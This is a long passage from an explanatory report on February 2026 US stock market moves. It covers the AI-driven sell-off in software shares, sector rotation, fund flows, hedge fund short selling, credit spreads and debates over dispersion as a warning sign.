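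Block's rise shows that investors saw AI as a possible benefit to companies outside technology hardware, which could use it to cut costs, as well as a threat. The layoffs may not explain the whole rise, because Block published its quarterly results at the same time. Dorsey's letter is also the company's own account of why it dismissed people. But if he was right about other companies, the news was bad for firms that charge for software per user. Employers might also need less office space, which was one of the fears behind the fall in CBRE's shares.

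### Returns for the month

The headline indexes changed little in February. The table shows their price returns. The year-to-date figures come from Barchart's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/27/2026* (2026), and the February figures are calculated from those and the index levels at the end of January.

| | February | Year to February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Dow | +0.2% | +1.9% |
| S&P 500 | −0.9% | +0.5% |
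| Nasdaq Composite | −3.4% | −2.5% |
| Russell 2000 | +0.7% | +6.1% |

The Dow was up about 2.7% for the month at its record on February 10, but it lost nearly all of that gain over the next two and a half weeks. The S&P 500 fell for only the second month in ten. The Nasdaq 100 was also down for the year by mid-month. The equal-weighted S&P 500 did better than any of the large-company indexes in the table. Its lead over the standard version for the year was already 4.2 percentage points on February 5, and it grew by nearly two more in the week to February 13.

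The Dow beat the Nasdaq Composite by 3.6 percentage points over the month, but did not beat it on the three days when the Dow lost more than 500 points and reporters blamed the fall at least partly on fear of AI.

| | February 12 | February 23 | February 27 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | −1.3% | −1.7% | −1.1% | −4.0% |
| S&P 500 | −1.6% | −1.0% | −0.4% | −3.0% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.0% | −1.1% | −0.9% | −4.0% |

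Over those days combined, the Dow lost as much as the Nasdaq Composite and more than the S&P 500. The comparison is a little unfair to the Dow, because the days were chosen for its large falls, and tariffs and inflation also played a part. Even so, the Dow's lead over technology shares came from the first week of the month, not from holding steady when investors were selling.

Software shares fell far more than any index. The software fund IGV was down nearly 26% for the year by February 24, according to ETF Action's *Hardware Over Software*. It had lost 15% in January, so it had lost about another 13% in February by then.

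A fall of that size can have little effect on the S&P 500. Suppose software makes up a tenth of the index and loses 13%, which takes 1.3 percentage points off the index. If the other nine-tenths rise by less than half a percent, the index loses only 0.9%, as it did in February. The index can therefore stay calm while some of its members move sharply, and some analysts treated this as a warning in itself.

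Sector returns for the week to February 13 show the same pattern. Utilities gained 7%, while technology lost 2%, consumer discretionary (which includes Amazon) lost just over 2% and communication services (which includes Alphabet and Meta) lost 3.5%. Buchbinder and Turnquist thought the weakness of financial companies stood out more, because little of that sector is technology. Wealth managers and investment firms had brought the sector down.

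At the start of the month, Bret Kenwell of eToro said analysts were still raising their forecasts for software companies. By February 17, Turnquist reports, they had cut expected earnings per share for an index of North American software companies by just over 10% in four weeks, the fastest cut since December 2018. Buchbinder said a recession usually reduces software companies' earnings by about 15%. The lower forecasts therefore partly supported the fall in software shares, though analysts still expected earnings to grow by around 25%, and profit margins were holding up.

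Most of the fall in prices came from investors paying less for each dollar of expected earnings, as Kenwell had predicted they might, rather than from the lower forecasts. If a share loses 26% while expected earnings drop 10%, investors are paying about 18% less for each dollar of those earnings (0.74 divided by 0.90 is about 0.82).

### Rothschild & Co's three groups

The K-shaped split also ran through the technology sector. By late February SMH, a fund that tracks semiconductor shares, was about 35 percentage points ahead of the software fund IGV for the year. Someone who owned the whole sector would have seen only a modest loss. The gap reflected earnings forecasts as well as investor mood. Buchbinder noted that analysts had raised their 2026 earnings forecasts for other technology companies by more than they had cut them for software.

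To describe the split, Rothschild & Co sorted parts of the world stock market into three groups and followed their returns from October 1, 2025, to March 5, 2026.

| Group | Industries |
|---|---|
| AI beneficiaries | Semiconductors, capital goods such as machinery and electrical equipment, utilities |
| AI insulated | Cars and car parts, food, drink and tobacco, drug companies, property trusts |
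| AI exposed | Software and services, media, diversified financial companies |

The beneficiaries did best, the insulated companies came in the middle and the exposed companies did worst. Each group mixes industries that investors normally keep apart. Chipmakers are growth shares and utilities are defensive ones, but both sell something data centers need. Software companies and wealth managers have little in common except that their employees work mostly with information.

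The grouping is limited as evidence because Rothschild & Co chose the industries by judgment and published the result when it was already clear which ones had risen. A different choice could have narrowed the gap. Trucking is in none of the groups, and property trusts count as insulated although CBRE, which works for building owners, lost 12% in a day. The largest AI spenders are also hard to classify. Microsoft belongs in the exposed group as a software company, but it also builds the data centers that bring revenue to the beneficiaries.

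The chip and software funds are better evidence, because their owners set the membership rules long before anyone was sorting companies by their exposure to AI. ETF Action found the same pattern in other funds. Funds that hold cloud and subscription software companies were down 17% to 25% for the year. The only software-heavy funds that gained were those that invest in cryptocurrency businesses.

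Chipmakers mostly gained while software companies fell, at least until Nvidia's results, which suggests that investors were not leaving technology as a whole. The AI boom also helped markets in countries with many hardware companies. Rothschild & Co partly attributes Asia's best start to a year in more than three decades to the companies that supply AI equipment. US shares trailed those of other countries by 14% from the start of October to the end of February.

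### Heavy assets, low obsolescence

Many of the insulated companies became known as HALO companies, short for "heavy assets, low obsolescence". They own expensive physical assets, such as pipelines, factories or restaurants, and expect them to stay useful for a long time. Even with a good AI model, a competitor cannot copy a railroad. The opposite kind of company, such as a software developer or an insurance broker, has few physical assets and sells knowledge or handles information.

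The idea explains why cyclical and defensive shares outperformed the market together, which is unusual. Both kinds of company look relatively safe to investors whose main worry is whether software can do a company's job. In the BIS's comparison, the leading sectors from November to early March included industrials and materials, which are cyclical, and consumer staples, which are defensive.

A strong jobs report on February 11 also favored cyclical shares. Falling bond yields in the middle of the month helped defensive ones, because the steady dividends of a utility or a food company look better when bonds pay less. Buchbinder thought fear of AI's effect on the economy had helped push yields down.

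These motives are hard to tell apart in utilities, which investors could have bought out of fear of a recession or confidence in the AI boom. Turnquist took their 7% gain in one week as a sign of caution, since utilities rarely rise that much unless investors are selling other shares. Rothschild & Co counts them among the beneficiaries of AI because data centers use so much electricity. Lower yields would have lifted utilities in either case.

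Owning heavy assets did not always protect a company from the selling. Investors had thought of transport as resistant to AI until February 12, when they sold both C.H. Robinson and J.B. Hunt, though much less of J.B. Hunt. Office towers are also heavy assets, but they lose tenants if companies need fewer employees.

The largest technology companies met only half of the definition. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet were now spending on data centers, which are heavy assets, but much of the money went to chips, which may be out of date within a few years.

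HALO shares had also become expensive. Buchbinder calculated in mid-February that investors were paying about as much for each dollar of profit at consumer staples companies as at technology companies, although technology profits were growing faster. He thought both the enthusiasm for staples and the selling of technology had probably gone too far, and that patient investors would do better with technology over the following year.

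## Who sold technology shares and where the money went

Investors as a group cannot literally move money out of technology shares, because every sale has a buyer, but two reports described February's split that way. In Yahoo Finance's *Wall Street weighs stock market winners amid the AI scare trade*, Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at the financial company Truist, explained the split by saying, "Money's moving out of tech." Advisor Perspectives (2026) described investors moving cash from AI shares to materials, energy and consumer goods companies.

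Suppose a software company has 1 billion shares priced at $100. After bad news overnight, 2 million shares trade the next day at $90. The company's market value has fallen by $10 billion, but buyers have paid sellers only $180 million. Nobody received the $10 billion. Almost all of the loss fell on people who owned the other 998 million shares and didn't sell.

Prices can also rise without large purchases. BNY, a bank that holds securities for large investors, can see what its clients own. In late February, BNY's *Follow the money* (2026) found that utility share prices had diverged from its clients' holdings over three months, and that these clients were not buying in response to the gains.

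Moving a small amount of money out of technology shares can affect prices in other sectors much more than in technology, because technology is so much larger. The strategist JC O'Hara makes this point in GMT8 Press' *US stocks trigger a "big rotation of funds"*. If technology is a third of the S&P 500 and energy about 3%, investors who move 1% of their technology holdings into energy are trying to buy about 11% of the energy sector. The current owners will not sell that much at the old price, so energy shares jump while technology shares may barely move.

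Anyone who claims that investors rotated out of technology has to identify which investors did. The best evidence would be records of the same accounts selling technology shares and buying others within a few weeks, while keeping roughly the same total in shares. The records would also have to exclude short sales and sales forced by lenders or trading rules. No public dataset for February 2026 meets that standard, but several come close for some groups of investors.

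### Flows into and out of funds

US equity funds focused on shares outside technology took in $62 billion in five weeks, according to Deutsche Bank, more than the $50 billion they had attracted in all of 2025. The weekly pace was about 13 times that of 2025. The Financial Times reported the $62 billion figure in early February, and Bull Brief's *US Stocks Shift as Investors Embrace “Anything-But-Tech” Trade* quotes the article. The figure covers only money going into these funds, so it does not show where that money came from.

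A Deutsche Bank note from January 26, reposted in Tickmill's *Institutional Insights* (2026), reports one week's flows into and out of sector funds. Materials funds took in a record $6.5 billion, industrial funds $3.0 billion, financial funds $2.9 billion and energy funds $1.7 billion. Technology funds lost $1.4 billion, their sixth weekly outflow in eight weeks. The other four groups together took in ten times as much as technology funds lost, so most of their new money must have come from elsewhere.

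In the week to February 4, when investors sold software shares most heavily, they withdrew $2.34 billion from US technology funds and put $2.11 billion into industrial funds and $1.44 billion into metals and mining funds, according to LSEG Lipper data reported by Catenaa. The technology outflow was less than a quarter of 1% of the roughly $1 trillion in market value that software companies in the S&P 500 lost between January 28 and February 5. US equity funds as a whole took in $5.58 billion, about half as much as the week before, according to Reuters' *US equity fund inflows ease as tech selloff weighs* (2026).

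In the following week, which included all three of the Dow's February records, investors withdrew $12.34 billion from US large-company funds and added $2.01 billion to small-company funds, according to *US equity funds see outflows on rate-cut uncertainty, AI worries* (Dogra, 2026). These outflows are a poor measure of a move out of technology. If a third of the funds' money is in technology, a $12.34 billion withdrawal makes them sell about $4 billion of technology shares and $8 billion of other shares, including Goldman Sachs and Caterpillar.

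In the week to February 18, technology funds attracted money again, along with industrial and metals funds, according to The Financial Express' *Global equity funds see biggest inflow in five weeks* (2026). Reuters put that week's inflow to US equity funds at $11.77 billion, the largest since mid-January.

*U.S. Monthly Update* (Adkins, 2026) gives Lipper's totals for where fund investors put their money over the whole month. The table omits a few smaller categories, so the rows do not add up exactly.

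| Type of fund | Net flow in February, in billions |
|---|---|
| Developed markets outside the US | +$18.7 |
| US companies of all sizes (multi-cap) | +$17.4 |
| Emerging markets | +$12.3 |
| Single sectors | +$6.5 |
| Dividend-paying shares (equity income) | +$3.9 |
| US small companies | +$1.2 |
| US medium-sized companies | −$5.7 |
| US large companies | −$16.1 |
| All equity funds | +$40.3 |

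Equity funds had a net inflow more than twice as large in February as in January, and about three-quarters of it went to foreign shares. The outflow from large-company funds was slightly smaller than the inflow to multi-cap funds. Many multi-cap funds hold the same technology giants, so the two flows together may have had little effect on demand for Nvidia or Microsoft.

Small companies, which had led the market in January, attracted only $1.2 billion. Inflows to sector funds fell from $22.9 billion in January to $6.5 billion in February, the month when most people started talking about a rotation.

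As in January, some of the money that moved abroad went into AI. South Korean equity funds had a record inflow in the week to February 4, and Taiwanese funds took in more than $1 billion, according to ISI Markets, which publishes figures from the fund tracker EPFR. Both markets are full of chipmakers. ISI Markets found that investors were still adding to funds that specialize in AI at the end of the month.

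Some investors also became more cautious. US money market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt, took in $68.8 billion in February after an outflow of $40 billion in January, and bond funds took in $78.1 billion. Adkins attributes the move into money market funds mainly to a report of higher inflation, which made interest rate cuts less likely and cash more attractive.

The trackers disagree about amounts. Lipper counted $22.9 billion going into all US sector funds in January, which is hard to reconcile with Deutsche Bank's $62 billion for about the same period unless Deutsche Bank included many other funds. Lipper's own figures also conflict. Kitco's *From 'buy America' to 'bye America', Wall Street exodus gathers pace* (2026) cites Lipper data showing that US-based investors withdrew $52 billion from US equity products in the first eight weeks of 2026, the most for that period since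 at least 2010. But the weekly Lipper totals that Reuters reported for the four weeks to February 18 add up to an inflow of almost $27 billion. The totals evidently depend on which funds and investors Lipper includes. The direction of the flows is more reliable, and nearly all the counts show that foreign funds gained. European funds took in $17.53 billion in the week to February 11, the most since at least 2022, according to The Financial Express' *Europe, Asia lead equity fund inflows as US records weekly outflow* (2026).

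All fund data also omit pension funds, insurers and others that own shares directly, as well as what the manager of a general fund buys and sells within it.

### What large institutions owned and preferred

State Street, a custodian bank, holds securities for pension funds, insurers and other institutions. Its *Institutional Investor Indicators* (2026) shows that the share of these institutions' portfolios in equities hardly changed in February and stayed close to its highest level in 20 years. Within equities, the institutions sharply cut their software holdings, to the lowest level relative to the market since the dot-com crash. They also sold semiconductor shares and bought technology hardware. State Street concluded that this was "not a generalized move out of technology-related equities".

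State Street provides the best evidence that large investors deliberately rotated, because its data show what they sold, what they bought and that they stayed in shares. The data also indicate that much of the money institutions took out of software stayed in technology, which contradicts the usual description of where it went.

BNY's clients, by contrast, sold software and bought makers of household and personal products in matching amounts in the second half of February, according to BNY's *Carry favorites at risk from rebalancing* (2026). This looks like a move from technology into defensive shares, but the dollar amounts may not have matched. Household products are a much smaller industry than software, and BNY may scale its flows to the size of each industry, as such indicators often do. BNY also noted that the flows had not sped up toward the end of the month and inferred that its clients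 were in no rush.

Institutions had been reducing their US software holdings since 2023, according to BNY's *AI euphoria to zero-sum reality* (2026). But until late 2025, BNY's clients in developed markets still held more software than chip shares, relative to their usual positions (BNY's *Positioning cuts both ways*). Many institutions therefore still had a lot of software shares to sell when Anthropic released its plug-ins.

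S&P Global's monthly survey of fund managers covers just under 300 people at firms that manage about $3.5 trillion. They answered between February 2 and 5, during the worst of the software selling. According to S&P Global's *US investor risk appetite weakens for 1st time in 5 months* (2026), industrials became the favorite sector, with a net score of 43%. Energy's score rose from 4% to 34%. Financials, the favorite in January, fell the most, losing 30 points. Technology and health care also fell in the rankings. S&P Global's *US equity market investors’ risk appetite wanes amid shifting sector preferences* (2026) lists health care among the strongest sectors of late 2025.

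The managers also became gloomier about shares in general. In January, the proportion expecting US shares to rise over the following month was 42 percentage points higher than the proportion expecting a fall. In February, it was 7 points lower. A measure of their appetite for risk fell from 41% to 13%, though it remained positive. These answers suggest a mixture of rotation and caution, but the survey recorded preferences rather than trades, and people asked to name a promising sector in a turbulent week may name one that is already rising.

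### Settlement records and the second week of February

From January 30 to February 5, institutions sold technology shares, while hedge funds, index funds and individuals bought them. This estimate is based on Nasdaq's settlement records for about 1,300 companies, with accounts sorted by type of owner. Settlement is when the shares and cash change accounts, normally one business day after a trade.

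Lerner's remark was therefore accurate about institutions that week, but three other groups were moving money into technology. The shares fell because the institutions were more eager to sell than the others were to buy.

From February 6 to 12, institutions sold mainly industrials, financials, consumer cyclicals and health care. This doesn't fit well with a simple rotation out of technology, in which institutions would have used the previous week's proceeds to buy those sectors. The sales of industrials fit least well, since fund managers had just told S&P Global that industrials were their favorite sector. The Dow gained 1.1% between the closes of February 5 and February 12, even though institutions were selling the kinds of companies that make up much of the index.

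The AI scare trade offers a partial explanation: institutions may have been selling whatever they thought AI threatened, in any sector. Charles Schwab and the other wealth managers that fell on February 10 are financial companies, and the freight brokers that fell on February 12 are industrial ones. The February 12 selling may fall outside the period, though, because those trades settled on February 13 and Nasdaq may date its records by settlement.

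Institutions may also have been taking profits. Drug companies had been among the market's leaders since November, and industrial shares had risen strongly since the start of the year. Profit-taking explains the sales of health care shares better than fear of AI does. Either way, institutions had more than one reason to sell in those two weeks, and the phrase "out of tech" covers only one of them.

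S&P Global Market Intelligence estimates the same kind of flows by month. The table combines its February figures, from Scheid (2026), with its January figures, which Scheid (2026) reported three weeks earlier. The last row is the sum of the other four.

| Net purchases, in billions | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | −$47.5 | −$61.3 |
| Index funds and exchange-traded funds | +$21.0 | +$25.1 |
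| Hedge funds | +$3.1 | +$8.0 |
| Individuals | +$18.8 | −$5.3 |
| All four groups | −$4.5 | −$33.5 |

Institutions concentrated their February sales in software and capital markets, the industry that includes brokers and investment firms. David Sim, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, linked the sales to AI and to worries about private lending. Sales in both industries again suggest that institutions were avoiding companies exposed to AI, both inside and outside the technology sector.

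February 2026 was the second-largest month of institutional selling since the data began in 2022, but institutions had sold a net $493 billion over the previous 12 months, including long periods when technology shares were rising. Part of that selling probably reflects a slow shift from funds whose managers pick shares to index funds. When a saver switches, an institution sells Microsoft shares and an index fund buys them, even though nobody has changed their mind about Microsoft.

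The last row of the table also shows that the four groups together sold $33.5 billion more in shares than they bought in February. Every share sold has a buyer, so someone outside the four groups must have bought the difference, unless S&P put some owners in the wrong group. The buyers may include companies buying back their own shares.

Other sources suggest much stronger buying by individual investors. Osipov (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, which handles a large portion of their orders, found that their average daily demand for US shares between January 2 and February 13 was about 25% above the previous peak in 2021. Vanda Research, which tracks individuals' trading, had never seen them buy falling technology shares so actively, especially software (Wallstreetcn's *U.S. retail investors are bottom-fishing software stocks* (2026)). Vanda's finding agrees with Nasdaq's records for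 the first week. Individuals could still have been net sellers for the month if they sold other shares, or sold later. Scheid reports that they reduced their holdings in six of 11 sectors.

### Hedge funds and short selling

Hedge funds are the hardest group to classify as buyers or sellers. According to Nasdaq's records, they bought technology shares from January 30 to February 5, and according to S&P's, they bought them over the whole month. Goldman Sachs found nearly the opposite among its own clients.

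Goldman is a prime broker, a bank that lends hedge funds money and shares and processes their trades, so it can see their short selling. A fund sells short by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less before returning them. Stocktwits' *AI Fear Trade?* reports that from January 30 to February 5, Goldman's clients sold short a larger dollar value of individual US shares than in any other week since its records began in 2016. Their short sales were about twice their purchases, and software made up about 75% of their net selling of technology. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds ramp up short bets on US equities* reports that they also reduced their exposure to US shares for the fourth week in a row.

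The sources may disagree partly because they cover different funds. Goldman's data cover only its own clients, though these include many of the largest hedge funds. Short selling also complicates settlement records, because the borrowed shares often come from a pension fund or another institution and leave its account when they are lent. If the records do not separate loans from sales, heavy short selling by hedge funds could look like selling by institutions. Goldman's data are better evidence on short selling, because lending shares is part of its business.

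Short sellers bet that a share's price will fall. They have no technology shares to move out of, so their sales are not part of a rotation. If they caused much of the drop in software, part of what commentators called money leaving technology was new bets against it. Hedgeweek (2026) cites an estimate by the data company S3 Partners that short sellers had made $24 billion on software companies since the start of the year.

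Short sellers had also begun selling software shares before Anthropic released the plug-ins. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) measured how much of the North American software industry's market value was out on loan, which is a rough guide to short selling. The share was between 0.6% and 0.65% in the summer of 2025, about 0.85% at the end of December and 1.2% by January 20. The increase in those last three weeks equals about $3.6 billion for every $1 trillion of software shares. Short sellers' positions were still small compared with the holdings of the industry's other investors.

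Hedge funds cut their ordinary holdings as well. Software once made up as much as 17.7% of their net exposure (shares owned minus shares sold short). That figure fell from 7% at the start of 2026 to 4.2% a few weeks later, according to Fortune, and to 2.6% by February 5, according to Stocktwits. Even then, Goldman's clients owned about $1.30 of software shares for every $1 they had sold short, so as a group they still stood to gain slightly if software recovered.

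Hedge funds sold much more widely later in the month. In the week to February 19, Goldman's hedge fund clients sold shares worldwide at the fastest rate since the tariff turmoil of April 2025, and they were net sellers in seven of 11 sectors, according to Hedgeweek. They sold financial companies most heavily and bought energy, health care and consumer staples. The purchases look like a rotation into defensive shares and energy, but overall the funds sold more than they bought. Nasdaq had recorded institutions selling health care the week before, so hedge funds may have been buying some of what institutions had recently sold.

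*Hedge funds creep back into tech stocks after weeks of selling* (Mackenzie) reported that JPMorgan's hedge fund clients, meanwhile, were buying shares in the biggest technology companies and some of the software shares they had sold the week before. Yet only days later, Goldman's clients had their largest short positions in software on record and their smallest ordinary holdings, according to *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (Mackenzie, 2026). Goldman expected software shares to keep rebounding. When many funds are short, a rise in price can lead some of them to buy shares to close their bets, which pushes the price up further.

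Hedge funds also favored chipmakers over software companies. JPMorgan described the gap between their positions in the two groups as "very stretched", and Chessum called the whole episode a rotation within technology. The preference lasted into May, when Goldman's data still showed hedge funds moving from software to semiconductors (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse*). State Street's institutions, by contrast, sold both software and chipmaker shares in February and bought shares in other hardware companies.

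### Futures and forced selling

Some investors sell because they have to. A fund might hold $500 million of shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and $400 million of borrowed money. If the shares fall 5%, the fund loses $25 million and has $75 million of its own left. If its lenders limit its holdings to five times its own money, it must cut them from $475 million to $375 million. It has to sell 21% of its shares, whatever its managers think of them, and those sales can push prices down for other funds.

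Trend-following funds trade by rule, buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling. They do this mostly through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. In early February, Goldman estimated that these funds could sell $33 billion of US shares within a week and $80 billion within a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Stocks Face 33 Billion Dollar Selloff This Week*. The largest figures in that forecast depended on how far prices fell. The same analysts calculated that the funds had sold only $6.25 billion since the start of the year (Tiger Brokers' *Here's why Goldman Sachs is warning of more selling for stocks*). In late January, Deutsche Bank found them adding to their bets on the Nasdaq 100. Trend followers therefore cannot have caused much of the fall in software shares, which was already well under way.

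Asset managers appear to have sold Nasdaq futures by choice. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, publishes weekly positions separately for asset managers, dealers and "leveraged funds", which are hedge funds and similar traders (*Traders in Financial Futures*, 2025). Asset managers sold about $3.6 billion of Nasdaq futures in the week to February 3, according to LPL Research's *Weekly Market Commentary* (2026). Between mid-January and February 10, their net bet on a rise in the Nasdaq 100 shrank by more than $7 billion, MEXC reports. About $3 billion of that came from new short positions, and the rest from cutting earlier bets on a rise.

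The managers may have kept their technology shares, since a manager who owns Microsoft can sell Nasdaq futures to protect against a fall. The index includes both software and chip companies, so the futures sales can't be divided between the two, and the CFTC's categories don't show what the managers did with the proceeds. The sales are consistent with a rotation, but also with managers hedging because they were nervous.

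Forced selling is most plausible on particular days. The fall in chipmakers and other recent winners on February 4 looks more like traders abandoning crowded positions than changing their minds about AI. Cryptocurrencies were also falling, and Interactive Brokers' *Tech sector caught in selling mix* (2026) warned that their owners might have to sell shares to meet lenders' demands. On February 12, gold fell more than 3% and silver 11% along with shares. Fear that AI would replace software or freight brokers does not explain the fall in silver, but Deep News' *Energy, Staples, and US Treasuries Lead 2026 Gains* (2026) reports that some investors were selling metals to raise cash.

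Forced selling is a weak explanation for the whole month. Goldman found that hedge funds' borrowing relative to their own money rose in mid-February to nearly its highest in a year. If lenders had been forcing many funds to shrink, this ratio should have fallen. The ratio also rises when a fund loses money, as in the example above before the fund sells anything, so this evidence is not decisive. But Goldman's clients were also adding short positions at the time, which a fund would have trouble doing if its lenders were pressing it to reduce risk.

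The slow pace of the selling also suggests that fund managers chose to sell. Deutsche Bank estimates that over two months from mid-November, they cut unusually large technology holdings to average and raised small holdings of cyclical shares to slightly above average. The bank thought stronger profits outside technology had prompted the move. Managers also had little spare cash, about 3.4% of their portfolios in Bank of America's February survey (Baxter, 2026, *Why fund managers are 'uber-bullish' despite AI concerns*), so most had to sell something to buy anything else. In a later note, also reposted by Tickmill, Deutsche Bank called the rotation from November to February "unusually clean", since most rotations involve sharp losses and abrupt changes in which shares lead. That description fits the market as a whole but fits software poorly, because short sellers there joined the institutions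 that were already selling and prices fell by about a quarter in two months.

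## Whether the market was rotating or heading for a crisis

Many large investors rotated out of software shares in February, but a rotation can come just before a crisis, so the flow records do not show whether the market was healthy. Analysts who thought the market was healthy cited indexes near their highs, gains in most sectors, growing profits and low corporate borrowing rates. Others worried about unusually large moves in individual shares and about funds that had lent heavily to software companies.

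### The case for a healthy rotation

On the morning of February 12, DePorre (2026) wrote in *Indexes Are Masking Internal Market Chaos* that the S&P 500 and the Dow were close to record highs and that the market was seeing "rotation rather than massive liquidation". Shares fell sharply that day, but the S&P 500 ended the week only about 2% below its peak. High index levels are still weak evidence of health, because the S&P 500 also set a record in October 2007, two months before a deep recession began.

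The gains outside technology are better evidence of rotation. *Stocks are swinging like crazy while the S&P 500 goes nowhere* (Adinolfi, 2026) reported that seven of the index's 11 sectors were up for the year, and that 99 of its members closed at their highest price in 12 months on February 11, the most since November 2024. In *Market Internals*, a Citadel Securities note, Rubner (2026) wrote that "capital is not exiting risk" and calculated that 65% of the index's members had outperformed the index over the previous 30 days, up from 25% in late October.

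But a share can beat the index by falling less than the index. Adinolfi found that the last comparable jump in the number of shares beating the index came in 2001, as the dot-com bust was gathering pace. The new highs are more reassuring than the 65% figure because they show that many shares were rising.

Profit forecasts were also strong. UBS expected earnings at S&P 500 companies to grow 12% in 2026 and the index to finish the year around 7,700, about 13% above its level in mid-February. Almost all of that gain would come from profit growth rather than from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings. In *The Return of the Stock Picker's Market*, written for LPL, Turnquist (2026) cited forecasts that profits outside the Magnificent Seven would grow nearly 14%, up from about 10% in 2025. Analysts often fail to foresee recessions, so their forecasts would probably have looked good even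 if a crisis was coming. Results already published were firmer evidence. Rubner found that about three-quarters of companies had beaten sales forecasts and nearly 80% had beaten profit forecasts.

The Swiss asset manager Pictet made a similar case for shares worldwide. In its March outlook, summarized in Investment Officer's *Global Equity Rotation Without a Bear Market*, Pictet expected economic growth, lower interest rates, government stimulus and AI spending to keep the rally going while investors turned to Europe, Japan and emerging markets. It recommended holding more shares and fewer bonds than usual, but it also liked gold and the Swiss franc, which investors tend to buy when they are nervous. Similarly, the BIS noted that the franc rose over the winter even though investors were still willing to take risks.

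### What bond investors charged

Credit spreads matter most to this argument, because a financial crisis is a breakdown of lending. Kamakura's *The Credibility Risk in Credit* (2026) reports that the average spread on investment-grade bonds, issued by companies with good credit ratings, rose from 75 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at the end of January to 86 at the end of February. The average spread on high-yield bonds, issued by companies with weaker ratings, rose from 288 to 312.

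A rough calculation shows that these spreads implied little trouble. If lenders lose 60 cents of every dollar they are owed when a borrower defaults, a spread of 0.86% covers their losses when 0.86 / 0.60, or about 1.4%, of borrowers default each year. For high-yield bonds, the equivalent default rate is 5.2%. Lenders must have expected fewer defaults than this, since part of the spread pays them for taking risk.

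Investment-grade technology companies were losing a long-standing borrowing advantage, though. Many had plenty of cash and little debt, so they used to borrow more cheaply than other investment-grade companies. In February their average spread rose above the investment-grade average for the first time in 20 years, according to Cheng and Pichoud (2026) of Bank Syz. Given the month-end averages of 75 and 86 basis points, technology spreads must have been around 80 or a little higher in the middle of the month. At 80 basis points, a company pays $8 million a year more than the government would on each $1 billion it borrows, which is trivial for Amazon or Microsoft.

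Cheng and Pichoud link the change to heavy borrowing since late 2025 by hyperscalers, the companies building the biggest data centers. These companies issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the BIS. When a few companies sell that many bonds, they may have to offer higher yields to find buyers, even if nobody thinks they will default.

Fear of AI had a clearer effect on weaker borrowers. Spreads on high-yield technology bonds had been rising since November and began rising faster in mid-January, before Anthropic released its plug-ins. By March 31 they were near 400 basis points, according to MSCI's *Agentic AI Widens Tech Spreads, but Hardware Holds Firm* (2026). Among technology companies, spreads rose for IT consultants most of all and for makers of business software, but fell for chip and hardware companies. Bond investors were making the same distinction as shareholders.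 Spreads on high-yield bonds as a whole peaked at 346 basis points on March 30 and were back to 266 by June, according to Convextrade's *HY Credit Spread (OAS) in 2026* (2026).

An average spread can hide trouble at individual companies. Kamakura, which sells estimates of default risk, found that the risk at the median US company rose in February, while the average weighted by company size hardly changed. Its main example is Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for large businesses. On February 9 Kyndryl cut its forecasts, disclosed a review of its accounting controls and announced the departure of its chief financial officer. After a month steady at 77 basis points, the spread on one of its bonds rose by 282 basis points within a week.

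Kamakura's estimate of Kyndryl's three-year default risk had nearly doubled in the month before, from 0.48% to 0.91%. Even 0.91% is so low that few bondholders would have sold because of it. But the example shows that a narrow spread gives little warning of bad news that investors have not yet heard.

### McElligott's measure of dispersion

The most widely quoted warning came from Charlie McElligott, a strategist at the Japanese bank Nomura. He found that dispersion in the S&P 500, or how much individual shares' returns differ, was higher than it had been 99% of the time over the previous 30 years. After eight earlier cases of such high dispersion, the index's median return over the following year was -1.3%. Adinolfi reports that some of those cases came before the dot-com bust and the 2008 financial crisis.

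Adinolfi also writes that the average member of the S&P 500 had gained more than 10% in a month while the index barely moved. This cannot be right, because the sector returns in the same article average about 6% for the whole year to date. The equal-weighted S&P 500, a better check, was up 4.2% for the year on January 15 and about 6% on February 13, so the average share gained about 2% in those four weeks.

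McElligott was almost certainly measuring the size of the moves in either direction. Xtollo's *Broadening Leadership Can Be Healthy, But the Transition Is Often Choppy* (2026), citing Nomura, reports that shares "moved by an average of 10.8%". An article on Investing.com, *S&P 500: Calm Market Waters Hide Fierce Undercurrents* (2026), reproduces Nomura's chart, whose title is "S&P 500 Absolute Return Dispersion". Rubner gives the same kind of measure, and his figures show how it works:

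Dispersion = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ|) / n − |R|

Each r is one share's return over the period, n is the number of shares and R is the return of the index. The vertical bars mean that a 10% fall counts the same as a 10% rise. In the 30 days before Rubner's note, the average share had moved 10% and the index had fallen 1.4%, so the dispersion was 8.6%.

Suppose 60% of shares rise 10% and 40% fall 10%. The average move, ignoring direction, is 10%, but the average gain is only 2%, close to the equal-weighted index's gain for the month to mid-February. An average gain of 10% would have been strong evidence of a boom outside technology, but an average move of 10% shows only that there were many large gains and losses. Nationwide (2026) counted about 128 members of the S&P 500 that had moved more than 20% in either direction early in the year, and roughly 101 that had moved less than 5%.

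### What eight cases can show

If the median of the eight returns was −1.3%, the index fell by at least that much in at least four of the eight years that followed. It could have risen a great deal in the others. A 1.3% loss is also a poor year rather than a crash.

Four losses in eight could easily be chance. The S&P 500 falls in roughly one year out of four. If the eight cases were independent and dispersion had no effect at all, the probability of four or more losses would be

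1 − (0.75⁸ + 8 × 0.25 × 0.75⁷ + 28 × 0.25² × 0.75⁶ + 56 × 0.25³ × 0.75⁵) ≈ 11%

The cases probably were not independent, which weakens the evidence further. When two readings come a few months apart in the same bear market, the one-year returns that follow them largely overlap, so they are closer to one case than two. McElligott also checked returns over several periods, which made it more likely that one of them would look bad by chance. According to Tickmill, returns were stable over the first month, turned negative after two or three months and were still weak after a year.

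TrendLabs' *Word of the Year* (2026) objects that similar dispersion readings in October 1998 and late 2008 came before very strong returns. Dispersion was high near both the start and the end of the 2008 crisis, so an investor who sold whenever it was high would have avoided some losses but missed some of the best gains. TrendLabs concludes that extreme dispersion means "not much" for the market as a whole. This conclusion goes a little too far, because high dispersion could still make both very good and very bad years more common without favoring either.

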